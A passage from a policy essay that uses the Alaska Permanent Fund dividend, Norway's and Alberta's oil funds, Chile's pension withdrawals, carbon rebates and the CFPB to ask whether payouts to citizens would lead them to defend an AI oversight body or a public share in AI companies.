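Hammond's successor, Bill Sheffield, disliked the dividend. According to Hammond's memoir, Sheffield came within one vote of abolishing it before deciding that doing so would be political suicide. In 1990 Hammond called a press conference to get the candidates for governor on record about the fund. A few days later Walter Hickel, who went on to win, took out a full-page advertisement promising to veto any use of the fund except for dividends and protection against inflation.

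The clearest test came in 1999, after oil prices collapsed. Legislators planned to help balance the budget with the fund's earnings left over after paying dividends and topping up the principal for inflation. Governor Tony Knowles insisted on putting the plan to a public vote, and 83% of voters rejected it.

Although the vote was only advisory and legislators already had the legal power to spend the money, they backed down. Marks (2017), in *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, found that by 2017 they had still spent no substantial amount of earnings on anything except dividends and inflation-proofing. The result supports premise 2, since people with a stake noticed a threat and acted on it. But Hammond helped voters by arguing against the plan in about a dozen broadcasts and meetings, and voting takes less effort than organising.

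The plan promised to pay dividends first, so voters refused to release money they weren't due to receive. Hammond thought they rejected it largely because it set no limit on how much legislators could take. If so, they were defending future dividends against politicians they didn't trust.

### How the formula fell

Oil prices collapsed again from 2014, when Alaska was producing far less oil than it once had. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980 and had no general sales tax. Marks puts the state's 2017 revenue at $1.2 billion, against a budget of $4.3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for dividends, cutting the expected payment from about $2,052 to $1,022. Opponents sued and tried to recall him, and his approval rating fell. He abandoned his re-election campaign in October 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends.

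Hammond had wanted politicians to fear this kind of punishment, but it did not restore the formula. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators, including Tillion, had brought the lawsuit, arguing that the dividend law had already set the money aside and so Walker had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids lawmakers to commit revenue to a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. Dividends therefore have to compete for funding every year like any other programme, and the governor can veto them. Pensioners have a similarly weak legal claim under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Flemming v. Nestor*, but no president has halved their pensions.

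In 2018 the legislature passed a law to draw a set percentage of the fund each year for both dividends and public services. *The Role of Sovereign Wealth Funds in Saving, Stabilization, and Generating Income* (Rietveld, 2020) gives the rate as 5.25% of the fund's average market value, falling to 5% from the 2022 fiscal year. Legislators decide the split between dividends and services in each budget. Within two decades of the vote against using even leftover earnings, the fund had become the state government's main source of money. The draw now provides about two-thirds of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation.

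### The $1,000 dividends of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Alaska's oil wealth fund was worth about $83 billion and paid each recipient $1,000. The old formula would have paid each of them about $3,800 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). Adjusted for inflation, the $1,000 payment was the lowest dividend since the programme began (Sorrell, 2025, *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD*).

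Hernandez, in *Alaska Senate Passes Balanced FY 2026 Budget With $150M Fiscal Buffer*, puts the cost of the $1,000 dividend at $685 million, or 18% of the year's $3.8 billion draw from the fund. A $3,800 dividend for the same number of people would have cost about $2.6 billion and left less than a third of the draw for public services.

Neither chamber passed a dividend close to $3,800 in 2026. In April the House passed a draft budget with a $1,500 dividend and nearly $158 million in one-off money for schools (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). The Senate's version, which passed by 17 votes to 3, had a $1,000 dividend and a $150 energy rebate (Brooks, 2026). Negotiators settled on a $1,000 dividend, the same as the year before, plus $200 for energy. The $200 was a share of the extra oil revenue that resulted from the war between the United States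 and Iran (KSTK, 2026). Nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due to receive the $1,200 from 1 October (The Cordova Times, *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1*, 2026).

### The principal, the formula and the cheque

Alaskans may have been defending the savings, the rule that set their share, or simply the payment each autumn, and these three have had very different outcomes.

No legislature has spent the fund's principal, mainly because doing so would require a constitutional amendment approved by two-thirds of legislators and then by the voters. Recipients have never had to stop an attempt to pass one.

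By 2010, only $12 billion of the fund's $32 billion principal had come from the royalty deposits the constitution required, according to Goldsmith's chapter in Moss. Legislators had added the other $20 billion, which they could have spent: $13 billion to offset inflation and $7 billion in special deposits. Goldsmith treats the special deposits as a sign of the recipients' influence, because a bigger fund pays bigger dividends. He also credits the memory of the lost $900 million and a wish to keep money away from big spenders, so the whole $20 billion can't be attributed to the recipients.

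The legislature may now be less committed to topping up the principal. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026), an AI-written article, says that the legislature made no inflation transfer for the second year running. If that is right, inflation is eroding the principal without any breach of the constitution, and this has caused far less anger than there was in 2016.

Legislators stopped following the dividend formula in 2017 and have paid less than it required ever since. Goldsmith had written in 2010 that no legislator would suggest reducing the dividend for fear of losing "the next and all subsequent elections". But recipients found it harder to punish sixty legislators for setting a low figure every spring than to punish one governor for a single dramatic cut. Goldsmith had also noticed that when a change in the eligibility rules slightly reduced everyone's payment,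 the public ignored it.

Alaska has paid the dividend every year since 1982, even when the state faced a deficit of more than two-thirds of its budget. Recipients have probably made the dividend too politically dangerous to abolish, but they have not been able to stop legislators from paying only about a quarter of what the formula promised.

For premise 3, what happened to the institution that manages the money matters as much. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation publishes its holdings, meets in public and invests almost nothing in Alaska, which keeps local politicians' projects out of the portfolio. Goldsmith called the fund and the corporation probably the most respected institutions in the state. Yet Rietveld found that the corporation ran on a fraction of the budget of its counterparts in Norway and Alberta, and rated its resources as a weakness. The corporation's trustees, who had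 an interest in that finding, published the study. Still, decades of close public attention to the dividend had not produced similar pressure to fund the staff who manage the investments behind it.

### What the constitution did and what the voters did

Hammond's best evidence for the dividend was that legislators drew on a second savings account, on which no dividend depends, and left the earnings reserve almost alone. Alaska created this second account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, in 1990 to hold money from legal settlements with oil companies. Legislators normally need a three-quarters vote in each chamber to draw on it, and they are supposed to pay the money back. The earnings reserve should have been easier to spend, since that takes only a simple majority. Legislators still covered repeated deficits from the budget reserve, which Marks expected to be nearly empty by the end of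 2018.

This comparison suggests that voters achieved something the law did not. But the budget reserve was meant to be spent in deficits. Hammond complained that legislators had never repaid any of it. After his death, when oil prices were high, the account grew from $2.2 billion in 2005 to $8.7 billion in 2010, although it had no dividend recipients to insist on repayment. The reserve also gave legislators money to spend other than the fund's earnings. Once it ran low, they turned to those earnings, and the recipients could not stop them. Popular defence worked best when politicians had another way to fund the budget.

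Marks identifies three reasons why oil funds elsewhere shrank or stagnated. Some had no strict rule for deposits, some let governments spend the principal, and some continually spent their earnings on local projects or public services. Alaska's constitution prevented the first two, so the dividend can be credited only with delaying the third, which it did for about 35 years. Norway, whose fund is worth about twice as much per person as Alaska's, has never paid a dividend. Goldsmith concluded that without the dividend, Alaska would probably still have a fund, but a much smaller one.

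The recipients may not have been defending the fund's mission. Alaskans set up the fund so that later generations could still benefit when the oil ran out, and paying for schools and roads might be a good way to do that. Goldsmith reports the view that the recipients had "taken over the fund" and turned it from a savings account into a way of paying dividends. Many people had begun to call it the Permanent Dividend Fund. On this view, the 2018 law returned the fund to its purpose. Hammond's supporters would reply that the state can tax residents if it needs money for services, and that a legislature with direct access to the earnings will never learn to economise.

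The recipients also resisted a reform meant to strengthen the fund. In the early 2000s the trustees proposed limiting withdrawals to 5% of the fund's market value, so that it would keep enough of its return to offset inflation. The plan failed in the legislature after opponents calculated that dividends would soon be hundreds of dollars lower. Goldsmith wrote that the public saw any change in the fund's management as an attack on the dividend. People who watch an institution mainly to protect their payments may therefore block improvements to it as well as attempts to take its money.

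### Elections, savings and schools

Since the state stopped following the formula, legislators have had to set the dividend amount every year. They have usually set it higher when an election was near.

| Year | Payment per person | Legislative election |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $992 | Yes |
| 2021 | $1,114 | No |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
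| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

The payments for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include energy relief. From 2022 on, the payment rose in each election year and fell in each year between. This pattern fits theories of pandering, but the 2020 payment doesn't, and legislators had more to hand out in 2022 and 2026 because oil prices were high. With so few elections, nobody can tell how much of the pattern is due to politics.

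The 2022 payment could have been larger still. Associated Press' *Alaska Lawmakers OK Payments To Residents Of About $3,200* describes a tentative deal for a dividend of about $2,500 and an energy cheque of $1,300, with half of the energy money coming from the budget reserve. The deal would have paid about $3,850 in all, but the House vote to tap the reserve fell narrowly short of the three-quarters support it needed. Hammond had expected the dividend to protect the state's savings, but in this case a supermajority rule stopped lawmakers from spending savings on a bigger payment.

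Dividends now compete with services for state money. Bohrer reports that in 2025 legislators argued they could afford a dividend of only $1,000 if they were also to give schools more money and limit withdrawals from savings. In 2026, the $500 difference between the House and Senate dividends would have cost about $300 million, nearly twice the one-time funding for schools in the House budget. The final budget included up to $144 million for schools, according to KTOO's *Lawmakers land on $1,200 payout, as they negotiate AKLNG bill* (2026).

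Marks describes a proposed income tax that would have raised about $700 million in 2017, when the dividend cost $760 million. Many Alaskans thought they would be taxing themselves to pay themselves, and the tax failed in the Senate. Marks also blames the quarrel over dividends for delaying a lasting budget plan, which led legislators to use up the budget reserve. The "militant ring" of recipients protecting the Permanent Fund may therefore have hastened the reserve's depletion.

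### Whether the protection was worth its price

By 2016 Alaska had paid out about $21 billion in dividends. Marks calculates that if the fund had kept this money and earned its usual return, it would have held $80 billion more in 2017, or $135 billion in all. A 5% annual return on that sum would have paid for the whole state budget, with more than $2 billion left over.

This calculation assumes that legislators would have left the extra money alone for 35 years, and Hammond thought they never would. Marks accepts that the recipients' vigilance protected the fund from bad investments and runaway spending, but doubts that protection had to cost so much. The money did go to residents, and Marks cites an estimate that the dividend reduced Alaska's poverty rate from 11% to 9%.

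Marks suggests that paying out somewhat less than half the earnings might have protected the fund just as well. Alaska has been testing a version of this idea since 2018. The dividend now takes a much smaller share of the money, and recipients still follow it closely.

The dividend's defenders answer that cutting it leaves the fund unprotected, because people who expect little from the fund will not fight for it. Hammond wrote that most people agreed the fund would have been spent long ago without recipients to defend it. Defenders also argue that a cut is the least fair way to pay for government, because it takes the same amount from a poor family as from a rich one, and nothing from oil workers who live in other states. Hammond preferred to pay larger dividends and tax some of the money back, so that legislators would have to justify every dollar. Keithley (2026) repeats the fairness argument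 in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, noting that most middle- and lower-income Americans have little investment income to soften rising prices. For Allyssa Canoy, a single mother of two in Fairbanks whom Bohrer interviewed, the family's $3,000 in dividends covered a $2,600 heating fuel bill.

So far the fund has not collapsed, even without full protection. It was worth $55 billion in May 2017 and has since grown by more than half, though much of that growth came from rising markets. Legislators have also kept to the withdrawal limit they set in 2018. For the 2026 fiscal year they withdrew 5% of the fund's average value, exactly what the law allows. But the limit is an ordinary law that a later legislature could repeal, and Rietveld warns that a run of poor years could leave too little in the earnings reserve to cover the yearly draw. After more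 than forty years of dividends, the fund's managers at the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation do not want to rely on the recipients alone to protect it. They want a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts and extend the principal's protection to the whole fund.

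## Other funds, rebates and refunds, with and without payments to citizens

Alaska's fund had constitutional protection before it paid a dividend, so it's impossible to tell from the state's history alone how much the protection and the dividend each helped the fund survive. There are also no similar funds to compare it with. Many countries and regions have a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that the community owns, but only Alaska's paid its citizens a regular dividend, as Widerquist and Howard noted in *Exporting the Alaska Model* (2012).

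The remaining evidence comes from places that paid people in some other way, or not at all. Norway and Alberta saved oil money without paying a dividend. Chile gave workers individual pension accounts and later let them withdraw money. Canada, Switzerland and Austria attached payments to carbon taxes, and an American regulator made banks refund their customers. The last four cases resemble an AI oversight body more than any oil fund does, because the payments depended on a rule or an agency that powerful people wanted to weaken.

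### Norway and Alberta

Norway's parliament created its oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. All of the state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund, and parliament takes out what it needs to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. Under a spending rule in place since 2001, governments should over time withdraw no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they first estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. At the end of 2024 the fund held nearly 20 trillion kroner (about $1.7 trillion), so 3% came to roughly 590 billion kroner.

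The spending rule is only a guideline that a simple majority in parliament could drop. It also allows governments to spend more in bad years and less in good ones. Governments went over the limit in the early 2000s and again in 2020, during the pandemic, but later came back under it. The right-wing Progress Party had campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money at home. It entered government in 2013, and its leader, Siv Jensen, lowered the limit to 3% as finance minister.

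Withdrawals from Norway's fund pay for around a fifth of the government's budget, and the fund pays nothing directly to citizens. Everyone in Norway therefore has an interest in the fund, but not a personal payment they could lose. If parliament had instead shared out 3% of the fund equally at the end of 2024, each person would have got about 105,000 kroner, or more than $9,000.

In Norway, organised groups may have protected the fund in the way Governor Hammond expected dividend recipients to in Alaska. Economists had warned that spending oil income too quickly would push up wages and the krone, making other Norwegian exports too expensive. Manufacturers and their unions therefore had good reason to oppose rapid spending. Norway's parties have also agreed for decades on saving the money, though in 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical investment rules.

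Alberta is a closer match for Alaska, since both set up their funds in 1976 and have depended heavily on oil. Premier Peter Lougheed's government put 30% of the province's income from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources into the Heritage Savings Trust Fund. During the recession of the early 1980s, the province halved that share and began moving the fund's investment income into its general budget. In 1987, after oil prices had crashed, it stopped the regular deposits.

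At that point the fund held about C$12.7 billion. In March 2024 it held about C$23 billion, but it would have needed nearly C$30 billion to keep up with consumer prices. For most of 37 years, governments spent the fund's income and made only occasional deposits, though none emptied or abolished it.

Alberta's legislature could stop the deposits by changing an ordinary law, and stopping them took nothing away from any particular Albertan. Alaska's deposits would probably have continued even without a dividend, because the state's constitution requires them, so their survival is not good evidence that a dividend would have saved Alberta's. A dividend might instead have helped Alberta protect the money that legislators were free to spend, such as the fund's yearly income.

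When the province asked Albertans in 1995 what to do with the fund, most of those who replied wanted to keep it. But Albertans had little reason to notice how slowly it was growing. In 2006 Premier Ralph Klein's government made a one-time payment of C$400 to nearly every resident, but the money came from that year's budget surplus, so the payment gave people no reason to monitor the fund.

Norway and Alberta both went without a dividend and had opposite results. Norway shows that a public institution can last without a payout, even when its main protection is a rule that parliament could drop at any time. It is less clear whether other places could copy this. Norway had a competent civil service and high trust in government before it found oil, while Hammond wanted a dividend because Alaskans didn't trust their legislators.

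### Chile's pension withdrawals

Chilean workers own their pension savings, which gives them a stronger claim than a dividend would. Since 1981 the law has required employees to pay 10% of their wages into a personal account, which a private pension company invests. Until 2020, nobody could withdraw money from the account before retirement except as a pension.

In July 2020 the pandemic had shut much of the economy, and many families were still waiting for adequate government aid. Opposition legislators proposed a constitutional change that would let savers withdraw 10% of their accounts. President Sebastián Piñera and most economists opposed it. People banged pots from their windows in support, and more than four in five Chileans favoured it in polls. The Senate approved it by 29 votes to 13, and the lower house then passed the final text by 116 to 28, with some members of the president's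 own coalition voting in favour.

Congress allowed a second withdrawal in December 2020 and a third in April 2021. Piñera asked the Constitutional Court to stop the third, but the court declined to hear the case. Savers took out about $50 billion in all, roughly a quarter of what the accounts had held.

The 10% figure understates how much people with small balances withdrew. Each time, savers could take at least about one million pesos (around $1,300 in 2020), or everything they had if that was less. Someone with three million pesos could empty the account in three withdrawals. Millions of people emptied their accounts, including many who could least expect a decent pension. The loss also grows with time. If an account earns 4% a year above inflation, $5,000 withdrawn at age 35 would have grown to more than $16,000 by age 65.

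The withdrawals contributed to a surge in spending, and inflation passed 14% in 2022, which also affected people who had left their savings alone. A fourth withdrawal narrowly failed in Congress in late 2021. In 2022 Chile introduced a tax-funded pension for all but the richest tenth of people over 65, and a 2025 reform will gradually raise employers' contributions by seven percentage points of wages. Chile needed to raise pensions anyway, but taxpayers and employers are now paying for some of what savers took out.

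Chile provides the strongest support for premise 2. People knew exactly what they owned, pressed for it and won three times against a sitting president. But premise 3 requires them to defend the institution, and they used their influence to take money out of it. The pension companies were unpopular long before 2020, and protesters had demanded their abolition for years. For a family with no income, taking the money may also have been the sensible choice.

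The same feeling of ownership could protect the accounts from the state. When a convention began drafting a new constitution in 2021, a campaign called *Con mi plata no* ("not with my money") fought any plan to take over the savings. Chileans were ready to defend their accounts against politicians, but nobody protected the savings when account holders themselves needed cash. In Alaska, by contrast, no individual resident can sell a share of the fund or ask for it early.

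### Carbon rebates in Canada, Switzerland and Austria

A carbon charge raises the price of fuel according to how much carbon dioxide it releases. Because such charges are unpopular, economists have long suggested returning the money to the public in equal payments, so that people who burn less fuel than average receive more than they pay. The payment is supposed to give most households a reason to defend the policy.

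In April 2019, Canada began charging C$20 a tonne of carbon dioxide in provinces without an adequate carbon-pricing scheme of their own. About 90% of the money went back to households in the same province. According to Parliament's budget office, 80% of households received more than they paid. If people defend policies that pay them, a comfortable majority should have supported the charge.

In a study published in January 2022, the political scientists Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle and two colleagues checked whether it did. They surveyed people in five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Ontario and Saskatchewan received the rebate throughout, while Quebec and British Columbia had their own carbon pricing and no federal rebate. The first survey had 3,313 participants, and 899 of them completed all five.

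Support for carbon pricing changed little. In Ontario it ended within two percentage points of where it started, and in Saskatchewan it rose five points to only 32%. Support differed much more between parties. In the last survey, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favoured carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservatives, although a family's rebate did not depend on how it voted.

Many people didn't know they had received a rebate. Just after the first rebates, 55% of participants in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly said they had received one. In Alberta and British Columbia, where nobody had received a rebate, more than a tenth thought they had. Participants also underestimated the amount. Ontarians put the average household rebate at C$149 when it was C$217, and people in Saskatchewan put it at C$268 when it was C$444. The rebate came as a credit on one adult's tax return,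 where it was easy to miss.

Ignorance of the rebate does not seem to have been the whole problem, because telling people how much they received did not make them more favourable to the charge. In the fourth survey, the researchers showed half of 605 participants in the two rebate provinces a mock-up of their own tax return, with their actual rebate displayed prominently. These participants raised their estimates of the rebate but also became more likely to believe that they paid more than they got back, a change concentrated among Conservatives. The precise figure may have given sceptics something to compare with a cost they already thought was high.

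Switzerland has returned part of its carbon tax to residents since 2008, as a discount on their health insurance. In 2019 the discount was 5.35 francs a month for everyone. Of 1,050 Swiss residents surveyed that December, 12% knew that the revenue went back to the public, and 85% did not know about the discount on their bill. The researchers asked half the participants to fetch their insurance papers and then showed them where the discount appeared. Support for the existing tax rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but support for raising it even slightly did not change. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised both the tax and the discount.

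These experiments tested information about a rebate, and people who see a figure once in a survey may react differently from people who get a payment every few months for years. One way to make the money more visible was to post cheques, which the Smart Prosperity Institute (2022) reported the Canadian government already planned to do. From July 2022 Canada paid the rebate every three months, mostly straight into bank accounts. Some bank statements described the deposit so unclearly that the government renamed it the Canada Carbon Rebate and pressed banks to use the new name.

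The rebate didn't save Canada's carbon charge. By 2024 the rate had reached C$80 a tonne, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was far ahead in the polls with the slogan "Axe the tax". The Liberals, who had introduced the charge, chose Mark Carney as their new leader in March 2025. On his first day as prime minister, he ended the charge with effect from 1 April. A family of four in Ontario had been due a rebate of C$1,120 a year, far more than any likely payout from an AI regulator. The Liberals won the election at the end of April, though Donald Trump's tariffs and threats against Canada had more to do with their win than the carbon charge did.

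A Canadian family that lost the rebate also stopped paying the carbon charge, so its real stake was the difference between the two. That difference was hard to work out, while every filling station displayed the price of petrol. Alaskans don't have to make this calculation, because the money behind their dividend came originally from oil companies. Canada also kept its separate carbon price for heavy industry, which had never funded payments to households. Fewer people paid that price, and most voters never saw it.

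Austria introduced a carbon price in October 2022 along with a yearly *Klimabonus* ("climate bonus"), paid by bank transfer or in vouchers sent by post. In the first year adults received €500, half of it to help with inflation. In 2024 they received between €145 and €290, depending largely on how good public transport was where they lived. In 2025 a new coalition abolished the bonus to reduce the budget deficit but kept the carbon price, although a believer in payouts would expect the bonus to be the harder of the two to abolish.

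Austria's payment was easier to see than Canada's early rebate or Switzerland's discount, and nearly every resident got it. But it had gone out only three times. Alaskans had received seventeen dividends by the time they voted in 1999, and many had received one every year of their adult lives. A payment may be easiest to drop in its first few years, before people come to rely on it.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

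The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the best available test of whether people who get money from a regulator will defend it. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to supervise banks and lenders, and it can order companies to compensate customers they have cheated. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Trump Nomination of Brian Johnson to be CFPB Director* (2026) puts the total returned to consumers at more than $21 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who made the statement, first proposed the bureau and is among its strongest defenders.

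The bureau itself reported similar figures at the end of 2024, with $19.7 billion in relief and 195 million people eligible, or about $100 each. But "relief" includes cancelled debts as well as refunds, not everyone eligible for a payment gets one, and people cheated by two companies may be counted twice. Even so, tens of millions of Americans must have received something because of the bureau's work.

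In February 2025 Trump fired the bureau's director and put his budget chief, Russell Vought, in charge. Vought told employees to stop nearly all work. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB nominee Johnson pledges to restore accountability at agency* (2026) reports that Trump and Vought have both said they want to close the bureau. Vought defended the cuts before Congress in July 2026, and Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026) reports his view that the bureau had been "weaponized" before he took over. Many banks had long complained that the bureau exceeded its legal powers.

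The bureau's employees did the most to stop its closure. Their union, the National Treasury Employees Union, sued in the federal district court in Washington, together with consumer and civil rights organisations and a pastor who had been seeking the bureau's help with a student loan. In March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction against mass firings. The government had wanted to dismiss up to 90% of the staff.

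In August 2025 a divided panel of the appeals court for the District of Columbia sided with the government against the injunction, but the full court took over the case before the firings could go ahead. In March 2026 the government proposed smaller cuts. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) puts them at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) puts them at around half of the remaining staff. The lower figure probably excludes people who had already left.

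On 19 June 2026 the full appeals court refused to let the cuts begin and sent the plan back to Jackson. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026) points out that the order did not settle how far a president can shrink an agency without Congress. In July both sides agreed to wait for a new director. According to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026), the pause lasts until 60 days after the Senate confirms Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, or until 3 January 2027, whichever is earlier. The injunction remains in force during the pause.

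The city of Baltimore also sued over the bureau's funding in Maryland, as did Democratic state attorneys general in Oregon. The bureau draws its funding from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, which was meant to keep it out of yearly budget fights. In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve had no such earnings because it was running at a loss. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump nominates Stuart Levenbach to head CFPB* (2025) reports that the administration told a court the bureau would run out of money in early 2026 and could not get more. Jackson rejected the argument at the end of December, and Vought then asked for funds. But the lawsuits could not undo the cut Congress had already made, which lowered the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

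The bureau still exists, but it does less than the court victories suggest. AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) calls it largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity aimed at undoing earlier work. A judge can protect employees' jobs with an injunction but can't easily make their managers open an investigation. Mark Paoletta became acting director on 1 August 2026. On 17 September the Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11, along party lines, as Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports. Democrats objected that Johnson, a Capital One executive, was too close to the industry.

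The 195 million people eligible for relief have played almost no part as a group in defending the bureau. Consumer organisations spoke for them, and the Democratic politicians who defended it often cited their refunds, but the refunds did not make them a constituency of their own. This is probably because most had only one refund, possibly years ago, and some may never have connected it with the bureau, since it often came from the bank that had overcharged them or from a firm handling the payments. They would also keep the money even if the bureau closed.

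A government can more easily take away a future refund than a payment people already receive regularly. In July 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau released Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, from an order to return $80 million in overdraft fees. The customers owed that money had each lost an amount they could calculate. But people who have never received a payment may not notice that it isn't coming, whereas Alaskans know which month to expect theirs.

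### Comparing the cases

| Case | What people received | What happened to the payment | What happened to the institution or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | Public services, no cheque | None to lose | Grew under a spending rule |
| Alberta's Heritage Fund | C$400 once, from the general budget | Never repeated | Regular deposits ended in 1987 |
| Chile's pension accounts | Their own savings | Savers withdrew about $50 billion | Survived with millions of empty accounts |
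| Canada's consumer carbon charge | Tax credit, then quarterly payments | Ended in 2025 | Ended in 2025 |
| Switzerland's carbon tax | Discount on health insurance | Continues | Continues, but voters refused an increase |
| Austria's carbon price | Yearly bonus | Ended in 2025 | Continues |
| US consumer bureau | Occasional refunds | Government cancelled some | Survives under an injunction, doing little |

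The seven cases are enough to disprove the claims that a payout is necessary or sufficient for an institution to succeed. Norway's succeeded without one, and in practice so did Switzerland's, since hardly anyone knew about the payout. Canada's failed even though most recipients gained from the payout. The cases can't show how much a payout improves an institution's chances, because nobody assigned payouts at random, and seven cases that differ in almost everything else are far too few to separate the payout's effect from that of a country's parties, wealth or trust in government.

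The carbon rebates may also make payouts look weaker than they are, because governments added them to a policy they already expected voters to dislike. Without the rebate, Canada's charge might have ended sooner. The study of Canadian opinion gives little reason to think so, but it ended in 2020, when the rebate still came through tax returns and was easy to miss.

Visibility alone does little to explain which payments last. Austrians knew about their bonus and still lost it, while the Swiss kept a discount they hadn't noticed. But people can't defend something because of a payment they don't know about, so visibility is better understood as a minimum requirement. Regular payments over many years seem to matter more. Alaska's dividend was well established before its hardest test, while households didn't have time to start building the Austrian bonus or an American bank refund into their yearly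 plans.

People also have to connect the payment with the institution. Alaskans call theirs the Permanent Fund Dividend, which names the fund it comes from. Canadians linked the carbon charge to the price of petrol much more readily than they linked the rebate to the charge. If the recipients also pay, opponents can campaign on the cost alone. Fees on AI developers would avoid some of this trouble, as long as the developers could not persuade customers that the fees had raised prices.

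Chile's case adds the condition that people should not be able to turn their share into cash, which matters most for a fund. In a crisis they will want to, and a politician who offers to let them will be popular. Barring individual withdrawals removes the simplest way to spend down the fund, but a legislature can still spend it on everyone's behalf, for instance by raising the payment before an election.

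An AI oversight body would find it hard to meet all these conditions at once. Refunds from the consumer bureau depended on the bureau doing its job, so they gave people a reason to want a regulator that investigates. But their timing also depended on when companies broke the law, which made them too irregular for anyone to count on. People would more easily notice a fixed yearly payment, and its loss, but a government could more easily keep paying it after inspections had stopped.

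## A public share in AI companies and its effect on oversight

In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI each suggested giving the American public a share in AI companies. Sanders's version might pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year, ten times the $100 payout considered earlier, so people would find its loss much harder to ignore. But a share would also give people a reason to protect the companies' value, which an oversight body that does its job will sometimes reduce.

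Premise 4, that people's own interest aligns with the institution's mission, can hold or fail, as two hypothetical citizens illustrate. The first receives a share of AI companies' profits, and the second receives a fixed payment that stops if an oversight body does not run the tests the law requires.

| What happens | Citizen with a share in the companies | Citizen with a payment tied to testing |
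|---|---|---|
| A test delays a profitable model | Loses money | Loses nothing |
| A company pays a large fine | Loses money | Loses nothing |
| The government stops the tests | Probably gains, at least at first | Loses the payment |
| A model that passed its tests causes a disaster | Loses money | Keeps the payment |

If a government wanted to stop the tests, the first citizen might welcome it and the second would have a reason to object. The share works better only in the case of a disaster, because it gives its owner some reason to want safe models. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a $1 trillion company caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $1 trillion and other people would bear the rest. Shareholders therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

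### The proposals of 2026

In April OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a plan that included a "public wealth fund". The fund was meant to give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in an Associated Press report in Newsday. "AI-driven economic growth" could cover AI developers and any other business that profits from AI.

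Trump took up the idea in June, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner" in the industry. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, quotes him also promising from the Oval Office that "the public will become very rich". According to Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, the White House had not said how large a share it wanted or how it would use the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares towards Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025.

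Senator Sanders made a much more specific proposal on 18 June, when he introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), which would impose a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies, payable in stock. According to a summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

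The companies would pay with new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

Each year the fund would distribute 5% of its average market value. The bill lets the government spend this money on direct payments and on other ways of raising living standards, such as health care, education and housing, but not on bailouts for AI companies. The $1,000 figure therefore assumes that nearly all the money goes to direct payments.

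On 2 July, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake and had proposed that its American rivals do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

The timing of OpenAI's proposal invited suspicion because a gift of shares might have pleased the officials who were restricting AI models. In June, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had been discussing a possible donation of a 1% to 5% stake with the White House for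 more than a year. If so, the idea was older than the restrictions, although they may have made it more attractive.

Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met in June at Altman's request. Munis reports that Altman agreed the public should own part of the AI companies but would not support a 50% share. Sanders told the Associated Press that people who offered 5% were hoping to "buy off the public". If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake in it alone would be worth $50 billion, and distributing 5% of that each year would give each American only about $7.

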